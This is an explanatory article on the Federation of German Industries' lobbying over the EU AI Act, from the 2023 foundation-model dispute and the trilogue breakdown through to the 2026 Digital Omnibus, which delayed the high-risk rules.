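# The Federation of German Industries and the EU AI Act's rules on foundation models

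## The BDI and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) is the umbrella body of Germany's industry associations and the main lobby for the country's manufacturers. In 2023 it took part in a dispute over how the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, should treat foundation models. These are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament wanted the law to place duties on the companies that develop them, and the BDI wanted to limit those duties. In November, the governments of Germany, France and Italy came out against any binding rules for such models, which halted the negotiations a few weeks before their deadline.

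### An association of associations

The BDI's members are trade associations, each representing a whole sector of German industry. Companies are not direct members and can only apply to a separate supporters' association. According to the BDI's *Members* page, there are 38 sector associations, six of which share a membership. At the start of 2023 there were 39, according to the BDI's *Our mission Statement* (2023). The associations represent more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees in Germany. The same totals also appear in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the BDI's entry in the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government.

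According to the register, the BDI spent about €9.55 million on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of almost 39 full-time people for it. AI can account for only part of that, since the entry lists 162 legislative projects, and the first few concern railway funding, lorry drivers' qualifications and extra-long lorries.

The BDI has its own office in Brussels and also works through BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations. The BDI, Italy's Confindustria and the French employers' federation of the time were among the eight federations that founded BusinessEurope. The BDI's *Bilateral relations* page describes a regular three-way business forum that the BDI holds with Confindustria and MEDEF, today's French federation. The German, Italian and French governments acted together in November 2023, but the forum is not evidence that the federations arranged this.

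Most of the companies the BDI represents would be customers for large AI models. *Germany's Employers' Associations* (2023), a page on the portal deutschland.de, describes the BDI's members as ranging from the car industry to the sugar industry. The German Business Portal's *The Federation of German Industries (BDI)* lists associations for chemicals, construction, electrical goods, food and glass, along with Bitkom, the association of the digital economy. A chemical company may well buy access to a language model or build a smaller AI system into its plant, but it is unlikely to train a rival to GPT-4. On the face of it, such companies stood to gain from rules that made model developers provide information about their products, so the BDI's opposition to those rules needs explaining.

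### How the AI Act sorts AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to what people use it for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and for some others, such as chatbots, require a notice that people are dealing with a machine. Most AI would carry no new duties. Most of the text covers high-risk systems, which fall between the bans and the light transparency rules.

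An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a machine, lift or medical device, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in the draft's Annex II and needs an outside inspection before sale. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. The first route matters to German manufacturers at least as much as the second, because many of them sell machines and medical devices.

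Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, which early drafts called the "user", is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its duties are lighter, mostly following the instructions and monitoring how the system performs.

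This scheme works well enough when one company builds a whole system for one purpose. Suppose that one company trains a large language model, a second builds a tool on top of it that ranks job applicants, and a third, such as a car parts supplier, uses the tool to hire people. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use, so the second company is the provider of a high-risk system and the third is its deployer. The first company has supplied only a component, but it alone knows much of what the second must document, such as how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. The 2023 dispute was largely about what obligations the first company should have, and to whom.

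Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) quotes Parliament's definition of a foundation model: it is trained on "broad data at scale", designed to produce many kinds of output, and built so that others can adapt it to many different tasks. The Act distinguishes such models from the systems built on them, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface and other software to the model GPT-4 and is a general-purpose AI system. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" where Parliament had written "foundation models", and the lawmakers explained in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* that they wanted to keep models and systems separate for legal certainty. Before the final text, the Council had proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems, while Parliament had proposed rules for foundation models.

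### Three texts on general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no provisions on general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes how the subject then entered the drafts of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate under a presidency that changes every six months. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a, mainly to clarify that the Act did not cover general-purpose AI in itself and that duties would begin only when someone put it to a use the Act covered. The French presidency reversed this approach with a version in which some duties would apply to general-purpose AI that *might* serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency went further in the second half of 2022.

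The resulting Article 4b was part of the negotiating position that the Council adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk use, but did not apply the high-risk requirements to them directly. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Commission would first have to adapt the requirements through implementing acts, the detailed rules that it adopts later under powers in the law. A provider was exempt if, in good faith, it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The Council had therefore accepted the principle of duties further up the supply chain but postponed most of the decisions about them.

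Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, after half a year in which ChatGPT had made the subject famous. Its Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, whatever the eventual use and whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
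- use only training data that had gone through suitable checks, including checks for bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts;
- limit and record the model's use of energy and other resources;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
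- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database;
- for generative models, also tell people that they are dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The two articles therefore differed in what they regulated as well as in strictness. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November, compares them: the Council regulated general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk systems and left the adjustments to the Commission, while Parliament regulated the models themselves, before anyone had built them into a system, and wrote the requirements into the law. The presidency thought the same concerns lay behind both. That may be so, but only the Council's text made a developer's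 duties depend on someone's possible high-risk use. The BDI's objections to Article 28b start from this difference.

### The tiered approach

The Council, Parliament and the Commission agree on EU laws in closed negotiations called trilogues, where the Council presidency represents all the member states under a mandate from their ambassadors. Staff from the three institutions meet between the political sessions to work on the wording. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and hoped to finish the AI Act before its term ended, because European elections were due in June 2024.

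The first trilogue took place on 14 June, straight after Parliament's vote, and the second on 18 July. Both dealt with priorities and the easier parts of the law. At the third, on 2 and 3 October in Strasbourg, the presidency tried and failed to settle which systems would count as high-risk. It recorded this in a note of 17 October to the ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

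The same session in Strasbourg produced a tiered approach to foundation models, which seems to have come from the Commission, though people usually credit it to the Spanish presidency. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), which relies on press reports from the talks, describes the Commission orally proposing good practice in documentation and testing for foundation models in general and further duties, such as outside audits, for some of them. A Parliament official later told TIME that the Commission had proposed the approach. It appealed because the heaviest duties would fall on a handful of companies, most of them American. Gulf News compared the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also keeps its strictest controls for the largest firms.

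In its October note the presidency put the plan in writing. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it by standard methods, pass information on to the companies building on it and let those companies test it. Before release, providers of "very capable" models would also have to submit them to outside red-teaming, in which approved testers try to make a model misbehave, and set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, including risks to society. After release, independent auditors would regularly check these providers. The presidency admitted that knowledge of the risks was still developing, so a voluntary code of conduct would help providers work out how to assess them in practice.

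It was hard to decide which models were very capable because nobody had a good way of measuring capability directly. The presidency suggested using the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model as a proxy. It said the threshold should match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but gave no figure. A provider above the threshold could argue that its model did not belong in the top tier, and a new AI Office inside the Commission could in exceptional cases add a model from below the threshold. The "two-tier" proposal also had a third group, general-purpose systems with very many users (provisionally 10,000 business customers or 45 million end users), which would need outside red-teaming and risk management too.

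Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that the negotiators agreed on wording for classifying high-risk systems when they met again in Brussels on 24 October. They made progress on foundation models but did not reach a deal, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, and they set 6 December for what they hoped would be the last round.

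The presidency followed with a draft text on 5 November. In Taylor Wessing's summary, all providers would document what their models could and could not do and show that they respected copyright, while providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. A proposal on enforcement came two days later. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that it gave the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce some of these duties, if necessary by demanding access to the model. At this stage the open dispute between the Council and Parliament was narrower. The Council wanted the Commission to define the top tier within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

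### The breakdown of 10 November

Several member states then turned against the whole plan, though accounts differ on the date. Taylor Wessing puts the clash on Thursday 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications, and adds that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended it two hours early. Verfassungsblog gives 10 November, as does *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists.

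There were almost certainly two meetings, on 9 and 10 November. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023) confirms that the working party met on Thursday 9 November, with a discussion of the AI Act on its agenda. Parliament could not have walked out of that meeting, because the working party is a body of the member states and Parliament has no seat in it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on Monday 13 November, reports that a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI broke off on Friday 10 November, when Parliament's side left together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Most likely, governments raised their objections among themselves on the Thursday, and the presidency, having lost their backing, had nothing to offer Parliament on the Friday.

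The early reports name France and Germany as the leaders, while later ones make Italy's part clearer. When the three governments circulated their joint counter-proposal on 18 November, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* noted that all three had distanced themselves from the Spanish plan in the preceding weeks.

They objected to the tiered approach itself, so adjusting the threshold would not have satisfied them. Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that France, Germany and other states wanted the law to base its rules on the risk of AI systems, not of the underlying models, which would have taken the Act back towards its 2021 design. Taylor Wessing attributes the change of course to pressure from two young companies, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared that duties on foundation models would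 hold them back as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese competitors.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left the room. He said the following Wednesday, in an interview for the IAPP article *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that the previous Friday he would have put the Act's chances of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

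## Why the BDI opposed duties on foundation-model developers

By the time the talks broke down in November, the BDI had set out its objections to Article 28b in two papers. It wrote the first, *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) ("Core demands on the EU's regulation of artificial intelligence"), with the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA). That paper came out in July, and foundation models are one of its nine points. The BDI wrote the second, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), alone. Dated 19 September, it goes through the draft law article by article. The BDI assumed that only points already in the Commission's, the Council's or Parliament's text could reach the final law, so it mostly chose among those three versions, but for Article 28b its entry was "preferred approach: none".

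The BDI thought that regulating AI tools that have no specific purpose contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, but it also wrote that the final version needed a "suitable strategy" for foundation models. In July, the BDI and the BDA had similarly said that consumers' fundamental rights needed legal protection and that the rules should keep foundation models in line with European values. Neither paper contains a detailed alternative to Article 28b.

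### The argument from use

Both papers argue that the risks of AI arise from its use for a particular purpose and differ from one purpose to the next. The developer of a foundation model cannot assess or reduce the risks of each application, because it does not know what its customers will build and the number of applications may be unlimited. The company that decides what a system is for can assess and reduce that system's risks, so they conclude that the duties should fall on whoever sets the "intended purpose". This is also how the Act assigns most duties for high-risk systems.

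In a position paper that October, Bitkom (2023), the digital industry's association and a BDI member, gave the example of a foundation model that could be used to build both a system that screens for skin cancer and one that handles job applications. Skin colour is highly relevant to the first, because it affects the risk of cancer, but must play no part in the second. Bitkom concluded that nobody could sensibly assess the model's risks before knowing which system it was for.

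In their July paper, the BDI and the BDA added that it made no economic sense to hold every foundation model to high standards of performance and predictability when only a few applications needed them. They also rejected any blanket classification of foundation models as high-risk, but Parliament had not proposed one. Recital 60g of its amendments states that the duties on foundation models do not amount to treating them as high-risk systems.

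### Article 28b, clause by clause

The BDI objected most to Article 28b(2)(a), which required developers to identify and reduce risks. In July it said that developers could not identify all potential risks, but Parliament's text covers only "reasonably foreseeable" ones and allows developers to document those they cannot remove. In September the BDI argued more carefully that a developer often cannot reasonably know the risks of a concrete use, and so cannot take technical measures against them.

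It is unclear what the BDI wanted instead. In its September paper, the BDI first asks lawmakers to limit points (a) and (b), the second of which concerns training data, to risks that are already known and concretely identifiable. Two sentences later it asks them to delete point (a). Under the narrower version of point (a), a developer that knew its model tended to give dangerous medical advice would have to act. Deleting the point would remove that duty. The narrower version may have been a fallback, but the BDI did not present it as one.

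The BDI also objected to early assessments of a model's effects on democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It said governments, not companies, should define and evaluate risks to democracy, and that the duty would raise costs and hold back innovation. It wanted lawmakers to delete these requirements or replace them with precise ones. The objection is one of the BDI's better points on democracy, since Article 28b gives developers no way to tell whether a model threatens the rule of law. It is weaker on the environment, because another clause covered the model's use of energy and resources, which can be measured.

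The BDI also objected to Article 28b(2)(e), which it read as passing a system provider's duties up the supply chain to the model developer. It said this "can hardly work in practice". But Parliament's text only required model developers to supply documentation and instructions to help system providers meet their own duties. The BDI accepted part of this. It wrote that no company should monopolise information that others needed to meet the high-risk requirements. It also supported "limited information obligations", for instance on explainability (how far people can understand why a model produces a given output), but did not say where the limit should lie.

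The BDI also had customers in mind when it commented on the neighbouring Article 28a. In that article, Parliament wanted to protect small firms and start-ups from unfair contract terms when they bought components for high-risk AI systems. The BDI welcomed this and asked for the same protection for larger companies that had tried and failed to negotiate. It evidently expected some of its members to be the weaker party in such contracts.

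The BDI also opposed the three extra duties for generative models in Article 28b(4). It said a developer could help tell people that they are dealing with AI by being open about the model's architecture, but could not take responsibility for this without knowing how the model would be used. It also objected to the duty to build safeguards against illegal output, arguing that the line between prohibited content and free expression depends on the circumstances of each case. That is true of satire or an insult, but much less so of sexual images of children, which a developer can try to block without knowing who its customers are. Parliament had asked only for "adequate" safeguards in line with the state of the art.

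The BDI's position on the third duty, the summary of copyrighted training material, hardened over time. In July the BDI and the BDA wanted a discussion of whether it was feasible, and a clearer definition of a "sufficiently detailed summary". In September the BDI strongly urged lawmakers to remove the requirement as "technically unfeasible, very burdensome, or … already regulated". The BDI did not explain the change in either paper. It argued on legal grounds that no new rule was needed, because the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive already allows companies to mine text and data unless the rights holder opts out. But rights holders can hardly check whether a developer has respected their opt-out if they do not know what the developer trained on.

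Later events count against the claim that such summaries are technically unfeasible. The final Act contains a similar duty, and the AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 published summaries. It also reports vague and incomplete information in them, so their usefulness remains doubtful.

There was also some evidence in 2023 on whether developers could comply. The day after Parliament's vote, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a study by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They counted 22 requirements in Parliament's text and graded ten developers on the 12 they could judge from public information, with up to four points for each. Only Hugging Face, with its BigScience project, earned at least 75% of the 48 points. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Germany's Aleph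 Alpha earned less than 25%. But adding up the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points, and the team concluded that developers could meet all 12.

The study is a good answer to the BDI on disclosure but a poor one on reducing risks, because the team left out some of the most demanding requirements and admitted that its scores understated the difficulty of complying with all 22 requirements. Developers did worst on copyright, but low scores don't show whether companies were unable to disclose or preferred not to.

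### An invented example: the maintenance assistant

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between the two approaches. A German manufacturer of packaging machines buys online access to an American developer's language model and uses it to build an assistant that reads a machine's error log and tells technicians what to repair.

Suppose first that the assistant only gives advice and is not high-risk. Under Parliament's text, the developer still has to meet all of Article 28b, while the machine maker has to do little more than make sure technicians know they are dealing with AI. But if the machine maker trains the model further on its own manuals, it might count as a provider that "specialises" a foundation model into a generative system, and would then share the three extra duties for generative AI. That possibility gave manufacturers their own reason to dislike Article 28b, although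 the BDI did not use this argument.

Under the BDI's approach, the machine maker is responsible for the assistant because it chose the assistant's purpose. The developer may not owe the machine maker much information, because the BDI justified the information duties on the grounds that companies with high-risk obligations need the information.

Now suppose that the assistant also decides whether a stopped machine may restart. If the machine needs an outside inspection before sale, the assistant is now a high-risk system, and under either approach the machine maker has a provider's full duties. The two approaches differ in what the developer has to do:

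| Task | Parliament's text | The BDI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for foreseeable risks | Developer | Developer for known risks only, or nobody |
| Assess the risks of the assistant in the machine | Machine maker | Machine maker |
| Inform the machine maker about the model | Developer, with extensive documentation and technical access or other help where needed | Developer, with limited information |
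| Guard against illegal output | Developer, and the machine maker if it specialises the model | Machine maker, according to the use |
| Summarise copyrighted training data | Developer, and the machine maker if it specialises the model | Nobody |

The technical access comes from Parliament's Article 28, which also required a written agreement between the two companies on what help the supplier would give. The BDI did not object to that article in September, but in July it had asked that developers be allowed to exclude uses with particular risks. If the American developer excluded safety functions, the machine maker would have to drop the restart feature or find another model.

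### What only the developer can see

The main objection to the BDI's argument is that some problems arise during training, before anyone uses the model. One of Parliament's reasons for the duties, given in Recital 60g, is that a company building on a model is in a weak position because it has no control over the model's development. The machine maker knows what a wrong repair instruction would do and can test the assistant on its own machines, but it did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it.

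It also cannot tell how far to trust the developer's test results. A model may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with test questions. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although many of the indicators and some of the companies had changed. Developers that sell mainly to businesses did considerably better, with IBM at 95, so pressure from customers may help. That pressure had not been enough with the largest American developers, which scored in the middle.

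This makes Bitkom's example less convincing. Whether skin colour should count does depend on the use, but both the clinic and the employer may need to know whether the model itself was trained on enough pictures of dark skin. Bitkom wanted providers of general-purpose systems to supply documentation and instructions, even though it opposed rules for the underlying models.

The other objection concerns the burden on downstream companies. On 1 December 2023 Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place all burdens on them, because model developers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. It proposed that every commercial developer disclose basic facts about its model, and estimated the cost of each item. It rated most costs as minimal, but said that describing data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks would have "some cost". The estimates were informal and left out legal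 staff, but the BDI had given no figures.

Stanford CRFM, however, defended only part of Article 28b. It proposed what it called a compromise, under which only the models with the greatest impact would have to meet rules on data governance, energy efficiency and illegal output. Parliament had applied the rules on illegal output to every generative model and the others to every foundation model. Parliament also admitted in recital 60h that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed.

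The BDI was right that only the maker of a system can assess the risks of its particular use, but that does not justify exempting foundation-model developers from testing for faults that all their customers will inherit. The limited information duties do not solve this, because developers can pass on only what they know. If the law does not require them to look for risks, their documentation may contain little about them.

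### A divided business community

Other German associations gave more weight to the downstream companies. Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (4 October 2023) reported a joint appeal by the BVMW, which represents small and mid-sized firms (the *Mittelstand*), and the BVDW, an association of the digital economy. They warned that shifting responsibility one-sidedly onto companies further down the chain would overwhelm many mid-sized digital firms. The BVDW's president, Dirk Freytag, wanted the duties shared fairly along the whole chain. The BDI had also called for a "fair allocation of responsibilities", but it meant that developers should have fewer duties than Parliament proposed, while the two associations worried that developers would have too few.

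The German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, had accepted in July that foundation models should meet transparency and data governance requirements, provided these were proportionate to the risk. It accepted more on data governance than the BDI did.

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), the umbrella body of 79 regional chambers, took a middle position. Several million businesses, from kiosks to listed corporations, belong to those chambers by law, so DIHK had to speak for both developers and customers. In its position paper of 21 July 2023, *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)*, it doubted that developers could bear the cost of Article 28b and warned that start-ups might stop building foundation models in Germany. But it reported that many companies wanted a clear legal framework for these models.

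On 15 November the DIHK (2023) called for an approach that neither freed developers from all responsibility nor over-regulated them. It agreed with much of the BDI's criticism, calling the requirements on risks, data, performance and energy in Article 28b(2)(a) to (d) unrealistic. It also thought the tiered approach was immature, arguing that computing power was a poor criterion and that developers might build weaker models to stay below the threshold. But it wanted binding transparency rules for foundation models, because small firms in particular had to be able to rely on what developers told them. It said the voluntary code that the G7 countries had just agreed should not replace those rules.

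The BDI never explained why an association made up largely of AI customers asked for less than this. Part of the reason may be that it also speaks for the digital industry through Bitkom, whose members include almost all the global technology companies. The July paper also expresses the hope that Europe will develop its own foundation models. But manufacturers probably had a more direct interest in keeping regulation tied to use. If the law could regulate a model regardless of its use, they would find it harder to argue that AI in a factory should count as high-risk only when it affects safety.

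## What the BDI wanted changed in the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules affected most of the companies that the BDI represents more directly than the rules on foundation models did. A manufacturer that uses AI for a safety function in a machine, vehicle or medical device can become the provider of a high-risk system. It already has to follow product-safety law, which sets out the hazards it must control. For some products, that law also requires an inspection before sale by a notified body, a government-approved testing organisation. Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The BDI feared that the AI Act would add a second set of requirements and inspections.

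The draft dealt with this overlap by splitting Annex II in two. The high-risk requirements would apply directly to products in Section A, such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, on top of the product law. For Section B, which covered cars, trains and aircraft, the Commission would only have to take the requirements into account when it wrote new rules under each sector's law. In September 2023 the BDI asked for sectoral treatment of tightly regulated industries and named medical devices and aviation as examples, although the draft already treated aviation this way.

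### What counts as AI

The July paper by the BDI and the BDA, *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, asked for the Act to cover only systems that keep learning on their own. Under this definition, technology that industry had used for years, for instance in robotics, would not count as AI. By September the BDI had accepted a less restrictive definition modelled on the OECD's, because international companies need definitions that match across borders, but it still wanted the definition to include "learning capability". It also asked lawmakers to move some limits from a recital into the article, since recitals explain a law but are not binding. Otherwise, it argued, the Act would cover any computer program that produces an output.

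That last worry was reasonable, but the July definition would have excluded from the Act much of the AI it was written for. Developers commonly train a model, freeze it and sell it. A frozen model that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants can do as much harm as one that keeps learning.

### When AI is high-risk

The BDI wanted AI in products to count as high-risk only if it directly influences the safety-relevant parts that make an outside inspection necessary. For example, a heating controller might need an inspection only because of its radio transmitter, while the AI inside it shuts off the gas when it detects a leak. That AI would not be high-risk under the BDI's condition, because it has nothing to do with the radio. The Act already required such AI to be a safety component, which in principle excluded harmless functions, so the extra condition would mostly have exempted AI on which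 somebody's safety depends from the high-risk rules.

The BDI wanted a filter for the sensitive uses in Annex III, so that a system would not be high-risk merely because its use was on the list. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision, and Parliament wanted to exempt those that posed no significant risk of harm. The BDI liked parts of both versions. It objected to Parliament's procedure, which it said would require a provider to notify a regulator and wait for confirmation that it had classified its system correctly. This would burden regulators as well as companies. But a provider saves a lot of money by judging its own system harmless, so someone else may need to check that judgement.

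### Inspections, oversight and deadlines

In July the BDI and the BDA wanted companies to certify high-risk systems themselves. They argued that compulsory third-party checks cost money, delay innovation and hardly reduce risk, so lawmakers should require them only for especially risky applications in particular sectors. They also expected notified bodies to build up AI expertise too slowly, which would create a backlog.

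They gave no evidence for the claim that outside checks hardly reduce risk. A notified body may be the only outsider to examine a system before it reaches customers, and without one a regulator may not discover a fault until the product is in use. The warning about capacity was better founded. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the conformity assessment system.

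The BDI argued that a strict duty of human oversight might amount to a ban on fully autonomous systems, because some industrial processes run too fast for a person to intervene, and in others intervening could itself be dangerous. It therefore supported Parliament's wording, which adapted oversight to the context and the level of automation, and could also accept the Council's.

The BDI and the BDA also wanted companies to have 36 months to comply instead of 24, because standards bodies, authorities and companies all had work to do first. They suggested that AI in Annex II products might get 48 months. In September the BDI called 36 months "the absolute minimum" and backed the Council's text on this point.

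### The fundamental rights assessment

Parliament's Article 29a would have required deployers to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The BDI again listed its preferred approach as "none". It called the duty an unjustified barrier to market entry and said the duty added nothing, because Article 9 would already require providers to consider fundamental rights in their risk management.

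In the same paper, however, the BDI also objected to that part of Article 9, saying it was too broad and undefined to evaluate. If lawmakers had followed both objections, they would have dropped the second assessment and removed from the first the content that supposedly made the second unnecessary.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with the BDI's own argument against Article 28b that risks depend on use. The deployer is closest to that use. A bank knows which customers its credit-scoring system will affect and what its staff do with the scores, while the company that sold the system may not. Under the final Act, the assessment starts with a description of the deployer's own processes. The official justification, in the European Commission's *Recital 96*, is to protect fundamental rights efficiently, and the recital links the duty to services such as education, healthcare and housing.

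### What lawmakers adopted

The table compares the demands with the Act as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, before the changes of 2026.

| What the BDI asked for | What the Act provided | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI means systems that keep learning (July) or have learning capability (September) | AI systems infer from input how to generate output, and "may" adapt after deployment | Systems that have stopped learning count as AI |
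| Product AI is high-risk only if it affects the parts that make an inspection necessary | Product AI is high-risk if it is a safety component, or itself the product, and the product needs an outside inspection | The reason for the inspection does not matter |
| A filter for Annex III uses, with no notifying and waiting | Four grounds for exemption; the provider documents its assessment and registers the system | No waiting, but registration, and no exemption for profiling |
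| Self-certification except for especially risky applications | Internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics; product AI follows the procedure in its product law | Largely met for Annex III |
| No fundamental rights assessment | An assessment by public bodies and some private deployers | Kept, but most manufacturers fall outside it |
| Human oversight adapted to the process | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Largely met |
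| At least 36 months, perhaps 48 for product AI | 24 months in general, 36 for product AI | A year short for Annex III; the minimum for product AI |

The filter came closest to what the BDI had asked for. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a system that turns unstructured data into structured data. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and regulators can ask for its written assessment afterwards. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

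Under Article 43(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas certify their own systems, without a notified body. This was less of a concession than it looks, because the Commission had already proposed it in 2021 and the BDI and the BDA were defending that draft.

Article 27 requires a rights assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. A car parts supplier that ranks job applicants with AI therefore has no such duty, although hiring is a high-risk use and applicants' rights are at stake. The requirement also leaves out AI that is high-risk only as part of a product. Lawmakers kept the assessment but removed most of the burden it would have placed on the BDI's industrial members.

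### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The BDI was right in 2023 that 24 months was too short, because the standards that companies were supposed to follow did not arrive in time. Marcelin (2026) records in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

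In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act and postpone its high-risk rules. The proposal would delay the rules by up to 16 months for Annex III systems and up to 12 months for AI in products, but the exact dates would depend partly on a later Commission decision. Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) set out the BDI's response in a paper of 23 February. The BDI wanted a 24-month delay for both groups and a fixed date. It argued that companies would depend on as many as 35 standards and would need at least a year to put even one into practice. It also thought the whole package could not pass in time, so it asked for a separate, faster law on the dates.

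Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products from 2 August 2028. These dates are 40 and 48 months after the AI Act entered into force, so the BDI got less than it wanted in 2026 but at least as much as it had asked for in 2023.

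Under recital 39, a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The BDI wanted this explanation in the articles, where it would be legally binding, but lawmakers left it in the recital.

The omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI used only to assist users, optimise performance, provide convenience or serve similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI also no longer becomes high-risk by being part of a product that needs an outside inspection solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. These changes bring the law closer to the BDI's 2023 condition, and the gas shut-off in the heating controller would no longer be high-risk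 under the product route.

The BDI had less success elsewhere. It wanted the definition of AI to make adaptivity an essential feature, but lawmakers left the definition unchanged. The omnibus even includes a classification code for expert systems, which follow human-written rules. Lawmakers also left Annex III unchanged, although the BDI had wanted it to exclude tasks such as allocating hospital beds.

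The BDI again asked for the rights assessment to be deleted, this time because it largely duplicated the data protection assessment that companies already carry out under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It wrongly stated that Article 27 "requires providers of high-risk AI systems" to do the rights assessment, when the duty falls on certain deployers. Lawmakers kept the rights assessment but allowed deployers to reuse relevant parts of their data protection work. This is a sensible way to handle the overlap, because a data protection assessment covers only the processing of personal data.

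The dispute over the Annex III filter also returned when the Commission proposed that providers who exempt themselves should no longer have to register. The BDI welcomed this, although its complaint in 2023 had been about waiting for approval. Forty organisations opposed the change in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which called registration a vital requirement. A regulator can hardly ask why a system was exempted if nobody outside the company knows it exists. Lawmakers kept the register but reduced the information in it. The letter had objected to this too, because providers would no longer have to enter their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

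### Machinery and "double regulation"

The BDI's broadest demand in February 2026 was to merge Sections A and B of Annex I and treat every product as Section B treats cars and aircraft. In a later press statement, issued while the institutions were negotiating the omnibus, BDI deputy director general Holger Lösch focused on machines and robots. He said companies faced "double regulation" and that the AI Act should not cover applications already regulated under machinery law.

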